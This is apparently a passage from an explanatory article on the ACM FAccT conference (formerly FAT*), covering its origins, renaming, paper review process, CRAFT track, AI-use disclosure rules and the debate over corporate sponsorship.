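# The ACM FAccT Conference, Formerly FAT*: Founding, Change of Name, Programme, Funding and Papers

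## How the conference began and why its name changed

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is a yearly academic conference on how computing systems affect people and societies, especially systems that make or inform decisions about individuals. Its programme features computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists, philosophers and people from government, companies and campaign groups. The conference first met in New York in February 2018 as FAT*. It became a conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, in 2019, and took its present name in January 2020. Its latest meeting was in Montréal in June 2026.

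A case from the first programme illustrates fairness, accountability and transparency. The child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports that a child may be in danger. A staff member decides whether each report needs investigating, with help from a statistical model that predicts risk. Fairness concerns whether the predictions are wrong more often, or do more damage, for some groups of families than for others. Accountability concerns whether the staff member, the county or the people who built the model must answer for a wrong decision, and to whom. Transparency concerns what an outsider can find out, such as whether a family can learn that a model was used and how it reached its prediction. Fairness and accountability both depend on transparency, because people cannot measure unfairness in a system they cannot inspect or contest a decision they do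 not know about.

The organisers define the conference's subject fairly broadly. Their strategic plan (ACM FAccT, 2019) centres on research into the "sociotechnical problems" of computational decision-making, meaning problems that arise from software together with the people and institutions around it. The plan covers almost any such problem that is realistic in the near term. It excludes work that does not engage deeply with the social side and work on purely hypothetical problems, which on a plain reading includes speculation about machines of the distant future.

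### From a workshop to a conference

The conference grew out of a workshop series called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, or FAT/ML. (In machine learning, a program derives its rules from past data instead of having a programmer write them.) Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised the first workshop on 12 December 2014 in Montréal, as a side event of NIPS, a large machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS.

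The starting point for the NeurIPS workshop *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* was a White House report. President Obama had called for a 90-day review of "big data" at the start of 2014, and the reviewers concluded that decisions based on such data could discriminate unintentionally and make things worse for people who were already disadvantaged. They also worried about an "impenetrable set of algorithms" and asked for more technical expertise to stop discrimination. The workshop's abstract describes the event as a response to that request.

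The organisers asked whether a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories such as "lend" and "refuse", could stay accurate once its discriminatory biases were removed, and how fairness could be defined formally. They also asked whether researchers could build classifiers that are both powerful and easy to interpret. Another question was whether a classifier would still work if the public knew which signals it relied on, since people can then change their behaviour to suit it. Finally, they asked whether there were practical ways to test an existing classifier for compliance with a policy. Most of these questions are technical, but the organisers also wanted participants to work through the legal and moral issues together.

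The data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who took part in the 2014 workshop, was surprised that a major computer science conference had given a day to these questions. In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a report on the blog mathbabe, she recalled that when she left a job in 2011 to study them, they were, to her knowledge, on nobody's agenda.

The series then moved from host to host. *(F)airness, (A)ccountability, (T)ransparency and (E)xplainability in Data-driven Decision Systems*, from MPI-SWS, a Max Planck institute in Germany, lists its researchers' papers at the second workshop, in Lille in July 2015, and the third, in New York in November 2016. The 2017 workshop took place at KDD, a data-mining conference. FAT/ML continued after the new conference began. Its fifth workshop met in Stockholm on 14 and 15 July 2018, according to its call for papers, five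 months after the conference met in New York. Meanwhile, neighbouring fields had started their own workshops, including FAT/Rec for recommender systems, Ethics in NLP for language technology, and DAT for data and algorithmic transparency.

The organisers said they wanted a separate conference in order to bring in more disciplines. In a press release of 30 January 2018, they announced that ACM FAccT, then still called FAT*, would bring together a "burgeoning technical research community" and scholars from the social sciences, public policy and law. Their argument makes sense, because a workshop at a machine-learning conference draws mainly people who are already there, but the first call for papers still leaned towards computing. Five of its six tracks were branches of computer science and statistics, including one for measurement and algorithm audits, which test deployed systems for discrimination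 or other harm. The last track listed was for social science, law and policy, and was co-chaired by the researcher danah boyd, who circulated the call in 2017.

The call made one concession to the other disciplines by offering a "non-archival" option, which let authors present a paper but keep the right to submit it elsewhere. Computer scientists usually treat conference proceedings as the final place of publication, but scholars in many other fields need to publish in journals, which may refuse work that has already appeared. The option may explain some of the conference's early reach beyond computing, judging by boyd's emphasis on it.

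Several people share the credit for founding the conference. Barocas, by then an assistant professor at Cornell University, had helped organise the first workshop and served as the conference's general chair. Sorelle Friedler of Haverford College, a co-founder, co-chaired the programme committee. Joshua Kroll and Suresh Venkatasubramanian dealt with the press.

### New York, February 2018

The first meeting took place on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school, in cooperation with the school's Technology Law and Policy Clinic. A committee of 46 researchers had chosen 17 papers and 6 tutorials. The organisers expected more than 450 people and streamed the sessions for those who could not come. Michael Ekstrand reported in the following year's call for papers that the meeting had sold out with 450 attendees and had accepted 25% of submissions, which implies just under 70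 submissions.

Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor of government and technology, gave the first keynote and argued that technology is the new policy, because officials and firms delegate more and more decisions to automated systems. Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, spoke on the second day about why discrimination is morally wrong. Aditya Krishna Menon and Robert Williamson won one of the two best paper prizes for working out mathematically how much accuracy a classifier must lose to become fairer, and for providing an algorithm to make that tradeoff. Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues won the other for their study of the Allegheny County hotline, which Friedler singled out for combining statistical assessment with social context.

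Sebastian Benthall questioned how well the conference combined disciplines. In _Critical reflections on FAT* 2018_, he wrote that anyone who took it for a computer science conference "would be half right". He noted that many of the committee chairs were law professors, but that much of the research turned ethics into mathematics, an approach he thought had limits. Researchers had by then proposed about 21 definitions of fairness, several of which conflict. For example, if two groups differ in how often the predicted event happens, an imperfect risk score cannot in general both mean the same thing for each group and produce the same error rates in each. Someone has to choose between the definitions, and Benthall argued that this choice is political.

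Benthall also complained that few papers criticised large technology companies directly and that many looked at software in city and county government instead. The prize-winning Allegheny study fits that description. But the same programme included an audit of commercial face-analysis products by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which became far better known than either prize winner. Benthall wrote from an openly critical-theory standpoint, and his verdict that the meeting offered "technical band-aids" for systemic problems is harsher than the programme supports. But the concern persisted, and in 2020 organisers made room for it with CRAFT, a track for critique.

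### The ACM and the two committees

The papers from the 2018 meeting appeared in the proceedings series of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The ACM has been the conference's publisher and institutional host since January 2019, when the second meeting took place in Atlanta, and papers now go into the ACM Digital Library. ACM FAccT's *FAccT Conference By-Laws* (2020) use the word "affiliate" for this role. Each year's general chairs, who organise the meeting, file the ACM's paperwork to formally establish that year's conference and need the ACM's approval for their budget.

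The affiliation also brought professional rules. ACM FAccT states in its FAQ that it uses the ACM's definition of a conflict of interest, so nobody may review, or help to decide on, a paper by someone with the same employer. A reviewer who reveals the contents of a submission breaks the confidentiality section of the ACM Code of Ethics. For the 2020 meeting, ACM FAT* also required authors to make declarations from the ACM's author policy, including that the work was original and that the listed authors had written it.

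The organisers kept control of how the conference is run. The conference has its own by-laws, and one of the eight goals in its strategic plan is to remain an independent conference "not beholden to anyone".

*Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) describes the workshop series as "becoming a standalone ACM conference in 2018", but the conference's own website and by-laws give 2019. The confusion is understandable, because organisers were already using the ACM's name in 2018 to advertise the Atlanta meeting. In *Call for Papers*, a message of 22 June, danah boyd (2018) called FAT* "an interdisciplinary ACM conference". The agreement with the ACM evidently existed by then, but the first meeting had taken place without it, so 2019 is the better date.

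Two committees run the conference. The Executive Committee, with seven to nine members, sets strategy, manages the search for locations and organisers, and can remove a chair by a two-thirds vote. Its members serve a single three-year term. The term was two years until July 2022, and ACM FAccT's committee page still gives the old figure. The Steering Committee is larger and more advisory. ACM FAccT describes its job as representing the community, but it also approves new members of the Executive Committee and votes on changes to the by-laws, including a set on finances in 2023. Its members may serve two terms of two years.

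The Steering Committee and the Executive Committee share the choice of host city. Candidates for general chair apply about two years ahead, each proposing a location. The Steering Committee votes on every bid and approves the one with the most support, along with any other that wins at least half the votes. The Executive Committee then picks from the approved bids. The programme chairs, rather than either committee, decide on individual papers.

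### From FAT* to FAccT

The asterisk in the old name, FAT*, was a playful reference to computing, where an asterisk often stands for any string of characters. The name, pronounced "fat star", therefore covered FAT/ML, FAT/Rec and any similar names that might follow.

ACM FAccT says the conference dropped the name FAT* "to support greater inclusion", after a year-long process with input from the community and "an extensive auditing phase". It does not say who had objected to "FAT" or why. The organisers probably changed the name because "fat" is a common insult about people's bodies and made a poor title for a conference about discrimination, but this is an inference. The timing fits, since the Steering Committee ratified a strategic plan on 31 January 2019 that includes the goal of leading on diversity and inclusion, and the organisers announced the coming change of name at that winter's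 meeting in Atlanta. The plan also calls for a "culture of modesty" out of respect for the gravity of the subject. A jokey acronym does not suit that goal either, though the official explanation mentions only inclusion.

Finding a replacement took most of a year. In the summer of 2019 Michael Veale, in _ACM FAT* Final CfP + Tutorials, CRAFT Tracks & More_, was still asking readers to wait for a separate message about the new name. In their answers, the organisers do not say which names they considered or what the audit involved; presumably it was a check for unwelcome meanings. Two earlier suggestions survive from 2018, and both concerned the conference's values more than politeness. Benthall reported that Veale had proposed adding an R for "reflexivity", the habit of examining one's own part in what one studies, and Benthall himself argued for a J for "justice". Neither letter was added.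 In a call for papers from August 2020, Abeba Birhane (2020), in *CFP*, marked the letters that the new abbreviation takes from the same three words: F from fairness, Acc from accountability and T from transparency.

The Executive Committee formally changed the name in the by-laws. Amending the by-laws ordinarily requires two-thirds of the votes cast in the Steering Committee, with at least half its members voting. But the by-laws that the Steering Committee ratified on 8 January 2020, still under the old name, included a clause that let the Executive Committee amend them once, on its own, solely to insert the new name. The clause refers to a "2019-2020 name-change decision" without specifying who was to make it, so it is less clear who did what in choosing the name.

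The committee used the clause on 25 January 2020, the date of the change in both the by-laws and the strategic plan. The third meeting opened in Barcelona two days later, still under the old name, and ACM FAT*'s _Program Schedule_ (2020) has "ACM FAT* 2020" at the head of its pages. The conference website gives a slightly later date for the change, "immediately following the 2020 conference". Two attendees also remember it that way. Hongsup Shin (2020), in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*, placed the change right after Barcelona, and Gal Yona, in _My highlights from ACM FAT* 2020_ (2020), wrote on returning that the conference would "from now on be known as FAccT". Both dates could be right if the committee amended its documents just before the meeting and changed the name publicly at the end of it.

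Yona also expected the next meeting to be in Toronto, but it took place online in March 2021. It was the first to be called FAccT from the start. Both 2020 and 2021 appear as the year of the change because the organisers adopted the name in January 2020, fourteen months before that meeting.

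## How the programme is chosen and how it has grown

FAccT's programme consists mainly of peer-reviewed papers, tutorials and CRAFT sessions. Papers take up most of the timetable. Each year's programme chairs run the paper selection, and the 2026 chairs published a fairly full account of how theirs went.

### A paper's route through the 2026 review

FAccT 2026 received a record 985 full papers by the 13 January deadline, according to ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026). The chairs rejected 52 without review for breaking the submission rules, for instance by exceeding the page limit or revealing who had written them, which left 933.

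Each remaining paper went to three reviewers, who worked independently, and an area chair, a more senior reviewer who oversaw them. The chairs matched people to papers by their bids to read them, their declared specialisms and their past publications. Authors received the reviews on 20 February and had three days to reply in at most 5,000 characters, mainly to correct errors and misunderstandings. The reviewers and the area chair then discussed the paper in private. This round ended with 109 papers accepted, 304 returned to their authors for revision and 520 rejected.

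Sending papers back for revision, known as "revise and resubmit", is common at journals but was new to FAccT. Authors had three and a half weeks and one extra page to address the criticisms, and reviewers then had just over a week to reread the revised papers. The chairs accepted 216 of the 304 papers sent back, or 71%. The final programme had 325 papers, two-thirds of which had needed a second round, and the overall acceptance rate was 33%.

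The acceptance rate a year earlier was 26.8%, according to ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2025 Review Process* (2025). The 2026 chairs attributed the rise to good submissions and to the revision round. The revision round is the more convincing explanation, because it let authors repair borderline papers that earlier chairs would have had to accept or reject as they stood. The chairs offered no separate evidence that submissions had improved, and their predecessors had also credited quality for a smaller rise in 2025.

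The new round also upset some authors, who made every change the area chair had asked for and still had their papers rejected. The chairs replied that making the changes was necessary but not sufficient, since a revision can expose an old flaw more clearly or leave a paper less coherent. They advised their successors to say so at the start. Other authors could not understand why an area chair had turned down a paper with good scores. Area chairs were allowed to do this, but the chairs conceded that more time for discussion might have helped.

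### Focus areas and the two ways to publish

Authors label their papers with one or more of six "focus areas", which help the chairs find suitable reviewers. The 325 papers accepted in 2026 had these as their primary areas:

| Focus area | What it covers | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | Audits of data and systems, and the methods used to measure harm | 115 |
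| Experiences and interactions | How people use, perceive and are affected by systems | 78 |
| Power and practice | Norms and power relations, studied through history, sociology and related fields | 40 |
| System development and deployment | Building systems that are fairer, safer or easier to explain | 32 |
| Law and policy | Regulation, governance and legal doctrine | 30 |
| Normative foundations and implications | Moral and political philosophy, and the philosophy of science | 30 |

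The organisers have redrawn these categories several times. For the 2019 meeting, Veale (2018) circulated a call with eight tracks, seven for technical or empirical work and one for law, policy and humanistic critique. The 2020 meeting had three broad tracks, for computer science, law, and the social sciences and humanities. The current areas cut across disciplines, so a sociologist and a statistician can both submit an audit under "evaluations".

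Papers are not spread evenly across the subject areas. In 2025, when authors could choose several areas, more than half of all submissions carried the evaluations label, and the chairs complained that it no longer helped them much in choosing reviewers. In 2026 authors had to name a primary and a secondary area. Evaluations still accounted for 35% of the accepted papers, nearly four times as many as law and policy.

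FAccT's first call for papers included a non-archival option, which the conference still offers, mainly for lawyers and social scientists who need to publish in journals. The ACM Digital Library publishes the full text of archival papers but only the abstracts of non-archival ones. Authors present both kinds at the conference in the same way.

According to ACM FAccT's guide for authors (2026), archival and non-archival papers face the same standards and 14-page limit, and reviewers do not know which kind they are reading. Authors must choose when they register the paper and cannot switch later. Non-archival authors may keep their own field's citation style, such as the Bluebook used by American lawyers. Few authors choose the non-archival option. Of the 218 papers accepted in 2025, authors published 206 in full and 11 as abstracts, and withdrew one. The option removes a barrier for a few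 scholars, but it has not made the conference much less of a computing venue.

The review process can also put off newcomers, because this kind of conference reviewing is much more common in computer science than in other fields. In ACM FAccT's *Announcing the FAccT 2025 Call for Papers*, the 2025 chairs released public guides for authors, reviewers and area chairs, along with the review forms. They wanted authors who did not review to know as much about the process as those who did.

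### Growth and its strains

The chairs began reporting publicly on the review process only when they started a conference blog for the 2025 meeting, which probably explains most of the gaps in this table. The numbers of submissions in 2018 and acceptances in 2024 are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

| Year | Place | Submissions | Accepted | Rate | Attendance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
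| 2018 | New York | about 68 | 17 | 25% | 450 |
| 2019 | Atlanta | – | – | – | more than 500 |
| 2020 | Barcelona | – | – | – | – |
| 2021 | Online | – | – | – | – |
| 2022 | Seoul | – | – | – | – |
| 2023 | Chicago | – | – | – | – |
| 2024 | Rio de Janeiro | 725 | about 175 | 24.1% | – |
| 2025 | Athens | 812 | 218 | 26.8% | more than 500 expected |
| 2026 | Montréal | 985 | 325 | 33% | – |

Submissions have grown about fourteenfold since 2018 and accepted papers nineteenfold. Attendance seems to have grown far less. The 2019 figure comes from Georgia Tech's *Fairness in Machine Learning Conference Comes to Atlanta* (2019), and Knowledgespeak's *ACM FAccT 2025 to spotlight ethical frameworks for AI at Athens conference* (2025) forecast a similar turnout for 2025. However, "more than 500" is only a minimum, and the 2025 figure is a forecast rather than a count.

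The 2026 chairs wrote that the number of reviewers had not kept up with submissions. They had 640 reviewers, down from almost 700 a year earlier, for 21% more papers. The average load was 4.4 papers per reviewer and 7.4 per area chair. A small group stopped responding partway through, and the chairs had to chase them and then find emergency replacements. Some reviews had too little detail to be useful.

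Short deadlines made this worse. The chairs had to fit two rounds of review into the thirteen weeks between submission and final decision, and they wanted to finish early enough for authors to apply for visas.

The organisers have changed several of these arrangements for 2027. Papers were due on 3 November 2026, and final decisions are due twenty weeks later, on 23 March. Authors asked to revise will have a little over five weeks, including the year-end holidays. In its call for papers, ACM FAccT now tells every author to sign up as a reviewer and says it may reject papers whose authors do not. The chairs will not select everyone who signs up. A new layer of senior area chairs will help keep decisions consistent.

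Authors will also now send their reply to reviewers with their revised paper, after the first decision. This saves a step, but authors rejected in the first round will no longer be able to point out a reviewer's mistake before the decision. In 2026 this would have affected more than half of all submissions.

### Text written by AI

The 2026 chairs also had to enforce a new rule that every paper state whether and how its authors had used generative AI, even if they had not used any (ACM FAccT, *Submitting to FAccT 2026*). Authors could use such tools to polish grammar or format a table if they disclosed it, but not to "wholesale generate text". The wording left it somewhat unclear whether they could include a paragraph that a model had drafted and a person had rewritten. In a guide last updated in January, ACM FAccT (2026) also told reviewers not to write reviews with a language model, because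 it considers peer review a dialogue between reviewers and authors.

The ban was hard to enforce. Some reviewers and area chairs suspected that authors had used AI without saying so, and these suspicions took up time they should have spent on the research. The chairs called this "a difficult and unpleasant role" and asked their successors to create a system for handling such cases.

Their account attributes the ban to ACM policy, but this seems to be a mistake. *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, from ACM RESPECT, another ACM conference, quotes the ACM's rule that authors may use AI to create content if they fully disclose it. FAccT had chosen to be stricter, and in its guide for authors it justified the ban by "the values of the conference".

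That guide still contained the ban in August 2026. On 15 October, twelve days before abstracts were due, *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) announced that the conference would move closer to the ACM's position. Authors may now use AI to create content if they disclose it, but they remain fully responsible for the paper, and an AI system still cannot be an author.

The new rule is easier on reviewers, who no longer have to treat a passage that sounds machine-made as a possible offence. Hidden use of AI is still a breach, however, and is no easier to prove. Authors may also have a reason to hide it. The organisers of one session at the Montréal meeting, *Who Bears the Cost of Honesty?*, cited evidence that people think less of work and the person who produced it when they know AI was involved, and that this affects minority groups most. At FAccT, reviewers see the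 disclosure before they score a paper, because it is part of the anonymous submission.

### CRAFT

That session was part of CRAFT, the track for critique that the organisers added in 2020. Shin, who attended its first year, traced the idea to a 2018 NeurIPS workshop on "critiquing and correcting" trends in machine learning. CRAFT was meant for discussing the field's blind spots and omissions, and for hearing from people affected by computing systems as well as those who study them.

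People outside academia can also propose CRAFT sessions. ACM FAccT describes the track as a bridge to people in journalism, organising, art, education, advocacy and government, and the 2026 organisers included documentary film-makers and a fund that supports digital security. Paper sessions present finished research, and tutorials teach a method or a body of knowledge. In a CRAFT session, the audience usually does part of the work, and the result can take almost any form. Three sessions from 2022 led to a summary report, a blog post and a website.

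The first year included the CtrlZ.AI Zine Fair, named after the keyboard shortcut for "undo", which featured small, self-published booklets. Shin went to a panel that year on when researchers and engineers should refuse to build a system. Some of its participants wanted to give technology workers more say, and some suggested regulating certain AI systems the way societies regulate weapons.

At the 2025 conference in Athens, a session called *AI Workers' Inquiry* was about how AI changes people's jobs. Its organisers planned a panel of workers and union organisers, followed by an exercise in which participants examined their own workplaces. Their model was a questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote for workers in 1880. Another session that year led to a community vote on the conference.

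Two sessions from Montréal show how wide the range is, and only the first could have become a paper. It examined Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that federal agencies must complete before they deploy an automated decision system. Participants used informal logic, the study of everyday arguments, to find the unstated assumptions behind the agencies' answers, and the organisers planned to publish a list of further questions for lawyers and affected communities. In the other session, participants joined a Montréal collective of older feminist artists to weave an installation out of obsolete cables while they talked about ageism in technology.

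A separate track for critics can also marginalise them. Papers bring academic credit and a permanent place in the record, and workshops bring much less of either. The programme partly supports this complaint. ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens to Shape the Future* (2025) lists 217 papers and 18 workshops, the same as the number of CRAFT sessions that year. In ACM FAccT's *FAccT 2025 Schedule Overview* (2025), some CRAFT slots overlap with lunch. The timetable improved the following year. In ACM FAccT's *Tentative FAccT 2026 Schedule Overview* (2026), CRAFT shares afternoon slots with papers and tutorials, though it has to compete with them for an audience.

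But critics also publish papers at the conference, and the 40 on "power and practice" in 2026 went through the same review as the technical work. Without CRAFT, many of the people who run its sessions would probably stay away, because few campaigners or artists have the time or reason to write 14 pages for academic reviewers. Shin also pointed out that speakers on the main programme in 2020 had eight minutes each, which was too short to explain much to people from another discipline, and that CRAFT gave them room to talk to one another. On balance the track seems worth having, although it would have more influence if its results regularly reached the people who write the papers.

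### Visas, travel and the New York meeting

An accepted paper appears in the proceedings only if at least one author registers and presents it. The organisers expect authors to attend in person but allow them to present online if they cannot. ACM FAccT has also offered organisers of CRAFT sessions money for travel and childcare according to need.

Getting a visa takes time as well as money. The 2026 chairs issued their last decisions on 15 April, ten weeks before the meeting opened on 25 June. The 2027 timetable allows nearly thirteen weeks between the last decisions and the meeting.

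Tseng, Young and colleagues (2025) organised an unofficial one-day meeting in New York on 20 June 2025, three days before FAccT began in Athens. They wrote that recent events had changed how researchers, especially those on student visas, thought about international travel. They did not name the events, but presumably meant the US government's tightening of visa rules that spring, which left many foreign students worried that they could not return if they went abroad.

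The organisers gave priority to authors with papers at FAccT who could not go to Athens because of travel restrictions or lack of funds. They ran the meeting independently of the conference, streamed it online and had no money for travel. The programme had room for ten papers of fifteen minutes each, just under a twentieth of the number in Athens. It also included a CRAFT workshop and a group discussion about how to keep doing this kind of research with less federal funding and fewer student visas.

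## Who pays for the conference and why that is disputed

FAccT can help some people pay for travel largely because companies and foundations give it money. The most detailed public accounts are for the 2022 meeting in Seoul and appear in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023), a study that the Executive Committee commissioned. The conference took in $775,000 that year: $365,000 from sponsors, $223,000 from a one-time ACM fund and $187,000 from registration fees. It spent $786,500, including $190,000 on travel and accessibility grants.

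Sponsorship equalled nearly half of the conference's costs. Companies gave 71% of it and three foundations gave the rest. This funding is disputed because several of these companies build the systems that FAccT's papers examine.

### What sponsors get

All sponsors' contributions go into one general fund, so a sponsor cannot pay for a particular prize, session or group of attendees. FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* also rules out reserved places in the programme and gives sponsors no say over papers, speakers, committees or awards. A sponsor that gives $10,000 is thanked from the stage at the opening and closing sessions and gets a small logo on the website and one free registration. Sponsors that give $30,000 or more also get the contact details of attendees who have agreed to share them. A sponsor that gives $75,000 gets eight free registrations and its logo at the venue.

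The contact list sponsors receive is probably worth more to a company than the logo. Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that the list gives sponsors a head start in recruiting, and proposed a second one for universities, governments and civil society. The current policy mentions only the sponsors' list.

These rules keep sponsors out of the programme, but sponsors' employees still help to run the conference in a personal capacity. For the 2026 meeting, FAccT lists one of the four programme chairs and eight of the area chairs as working at Google. They are not allowed to handle papers by their colleagues, but they still have an influence that a company cannot get by sponsoring the conference.

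*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) lists the sponsors for 2019 and 2021, and ACM named those for 2025. Barocas and Hildebrandt listed the sponsors for 2022, and theirs is the only one of these lists that includes amounts.

| Year | Companies | Foundations and research institutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | DeepMind, Google, Microsoft, Spotify, Twitter | Ford Foundation, Knight Foundation, Luminate, MacArthur Foundation, Open Society Foundations, Schmidt Futures |
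| 2021 | DeepMind, Facebook AI, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Twitter | Ford Foundation, Luminate, MacArthur Foundation, Sloan Foundation, Vector Institute |
| 2022 | Amazon, DeepMind and Sony AI ($75,000 each); LG, Naver and Twitter ($10,000 each); Microsoft ($5,000) | Luminate ($75,000), Sloan Foundation ($20,000), MacArthur Foundation ($10,000) |
| 2025 | Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony, TikTok | Schmidt Sciences, Trustworthy Data Science & Security |

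Five of the eleven sponsors in 2019 were companies, as were seven of the nine in 2025. The number of foundations has fallen, but how the balance of money has changed cannot be determined without amounts for the other years.

### The pause of Google's sponsorship in 2021

The first public break with a sponsor followed the departure of two researchers who had led Google's Ethical AI team. Timnit Gebru left in December 2020. She said Google had fired her for refusing either to retract a paper on the risks of large language models or to take her name off it. According to Times Higher Education, Google maintained that she had resigned, and its head of AI said the paper "ignored too much relevant research". Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a petition supporting her.

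In mid-February 2021, Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had publicly defended Gebru. The company said a review had found several breaches of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential documents and other employees' private data.

VentureBeat described Gebru as a co-founder of the conference, and Mitchell was one of that year's programme chairs. About a week after Mitchell's dismissal, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a member of the programme committee, announced on Twitter that FAccT would pause its relationship with Google. Michael Ekstrand, one of the two sponsorship chairs, then confirmed the pause. The other sponsorship chair worked at Google, according to FAccT's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* for 2021.

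Ekstrand told VentureBeat that the Executive Committee had decided on the pause because Google's sponsorship "would not be in the best interests of the community" and would impede the strategic plan. He told Times Higher Education that the pause would last while the organisers revised their policy, after which Google could apply on the same terms as anyone else. Klaudia Jaźwińska, in Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding*, called the pause a protest against the firings. The timing makes that hard to doubt, although Ekstrand's published remarks are more guarded.

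The conference had distanced itself from Google, which had employed Gebru and Mitchell, but it kept DeepMind as a sponsor, although Alphabet owns both companies.

The 2021 policy described no procedure for vetting a sponsor. The organisers introduced one for 2022, set out in FAccT's *Sponsorship Benefits*. Steering Committee members had at least a week to object, with evidence, to a proposed sponsor. Every new sponsor went to a vote, as did any returning sponsor that drew two objections. Sponsors were accepted by default, and rejecting one required a majority of the votes cast, with more than half of the committee voting. If too few members voted, the Executive Committee could reject the sponsor by a majority vote of its own members.

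That year the Steering Committee used its new power to reject Google and Meta as sponsors, while accepting Amazon, Microsoft and, again, DeepMind. Barocas and Hildebrandt saw a risk that members would reject only companies that had recently been in the news and accept similar ones that had not. Their concern seems justified, since it is hard to think of a principle that excludes Google and admits DeepMind. Meta was a sponsor again by 2025.

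### The argument about corporate capture

Young and colleagues think the problem goes well beyond the choice of sponsors. They argue that companies have captured the conference, so the firms FAccT should be examining help shape what it studies and leaves out. In their account, technology firms take part because it certifies their commitment to ethics. FAccT publishes industry-funded studies alongside critical research, which gives both the same apparent authority. Critics who submit or review papers thus lend their reputations to work they might not otherwise support. They also say that people harmed by the systems FAccT studies are mostly absent from the conference.

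Young and colleagues' argument does not depend on anyone faking results. They draw on the history of the tobacco industry, which funded sound research into other causes of disease, such as heredity, and then cited it to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. They also cite reviews of drug trials, which found that company-funded studies could be rigorous and still, taken together, favour the sponsor because of what researchers chose to publish and how they interpreted the results.

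Their main example from FAccT is a 2021 paper about Pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job applicants. Applicants complete tasks similar to IQ test questions, and a model scores how closely they resemble employees the employer considers successful. Under US guidelines from 1978, it is a sign of discrimination if the pass rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest. If half of the men pass, for example, at least 40% of the women should. Christo Wilson of Northeastern University and colleagues audited the software against this standard and found that it complied.

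Pymetrics paid the university team and set the criteria for the audit. It also employed four of the paper's eight authors, including its chief executive. The authors disclosed all this and wrote that the company had contributed to the background, design and discussion but had not written or altered the audit's methods or results. They described the audit as conducted at arm's length.

The criticism is most convincing on the scope of the audit. The four-fifths rule only compares pass rates, so software can satisfy it while testing skills that have nothing to do with the job, or while copying an employer's poor idea of a successful employee. Young and colleagues object that the auditors accepted the company's definition of fairness and did not ask how such software affects the balance of power between employers and workers. But Pymetrics gave the auditors its source code, which companies rarely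 show to outsiders, and an auditor who refused all such arrangements would see much less, despite being more independent.

The suspicion that money affected the findings has less support. Young and colleagues think it unlikely that the authors would have submitted the paper if the software had failed the audit. That is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence, and a single favourable audit cannot establish a pattern like the one researchers found in drug trials.

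They also say that Pymetrics used the paper's acceptance at FAccT in its marketing, where it called its product "independently audited". But the company post they cite dates from May 2020, ten months before the conference, so it cannot show that Pymetrics used FAccT's approval to promote its product. It does show Pymetrics promoting the audit, in generous terms given who paid for it.

The case also has little to do with sponsorship. Pymetrics does not appear on the sponsor lists for 2019 or 2021, so a conference without corporate sponsors could have accepted the same paper. Wilson sat on the Executive Committee at the time, which looks bad, but that committee does not choose papers. Funding disclosure is a more relevant remedy. By 2023, FAccT required authors to name every funder and explain its role in the design, data, analysis and writing. However, authors added this only to the final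 version because review is anonymous, so reviewers of a similar audit might still not know who had paid for it.

Young and colleagues go too far in claiming that FAccT "forecloses critique". The 2021 conference published the paper that had led to Gebru's departure from Google, and the 2022 conference published their own attack on FAccT. One of those colleagues, Krafft, was an area chair in 2026. They answer, following earlier critics of universities, that academic criticism makes an institution look open and so helps it carry on as before. That may sometimes be true, but it lets them count both the presence and the absence of critics as evidence of capture.

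### The case for taking the money

The main argument for sponsorship is that it keeps the conference affordable. In 2026, ACM FAccT charged students and people from non-profits as little as 184 Canadian dollars to attend in person and company employees at least 1,467, with discounts for people from poorer countries. Charging company employees more lets the organisers recover some costs from industry without sponsors. But Barocas and Hildebrandt pointed out that attendees also have to pay for travel and lodging, and that high enough fees would keep company employees away.

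The 2022 accounts show roughly what the conference could afford without corporate money. Barocas and Hildebrandt put the essential costs, such as the venue, streaming and the ACM's fee, at $386,500, but the items they list add up to $336,500. The difference equals the $50,000 for invited speakers, which they class as optional. Fees and foundation grants would have fallen $44,500 short of even the lower figure, leaving nothing for catering, speakers or travel grants. The ACM's one-time fund would have filled the gap in 2022, but Barocas and Hildebrandt expected it to run out the following year. A meeting funded by foundations alone would therefore have needed higher fees, larger grants or a cheaper format.

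Larger grants are hard to find. Jaźwińska reviewed the sponsors of 25 leading computer science conferences and found no non-profits or government science agencies among the ten biggest. The US National Science Foundation typically gave a conference $15,000 to $25,000. FAccT already got a larger share of its money from sources outside industry than other computer science conferences did.

Barocas and Hildebrandt also doubted that foundation money is as independent of industry as it looks. Many foundations are funded by fortunes made in industry and invest in the companies that critics want to avoid. An academic conference that seeks foundation money may also take it away from campaign groups, which have fewer other sources of funding. Corporate sponsorship, by contrast, works as a kind of tax on companies that contribute to the problems under discussion. The comparison is a bit generous, since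 companies can refuse to pay and they get publicity in return.

A separate argument for industry's presence is that researchers who want to change how a company designs its products need to reach the people who design them, and often need its data as well. Sponsors may also take more notice of research at a conference they support. Barocas and Hildebrandt conceded, however, that companies can choose to support only the conferences that suit them.

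### The 2023 review and the new by-laws

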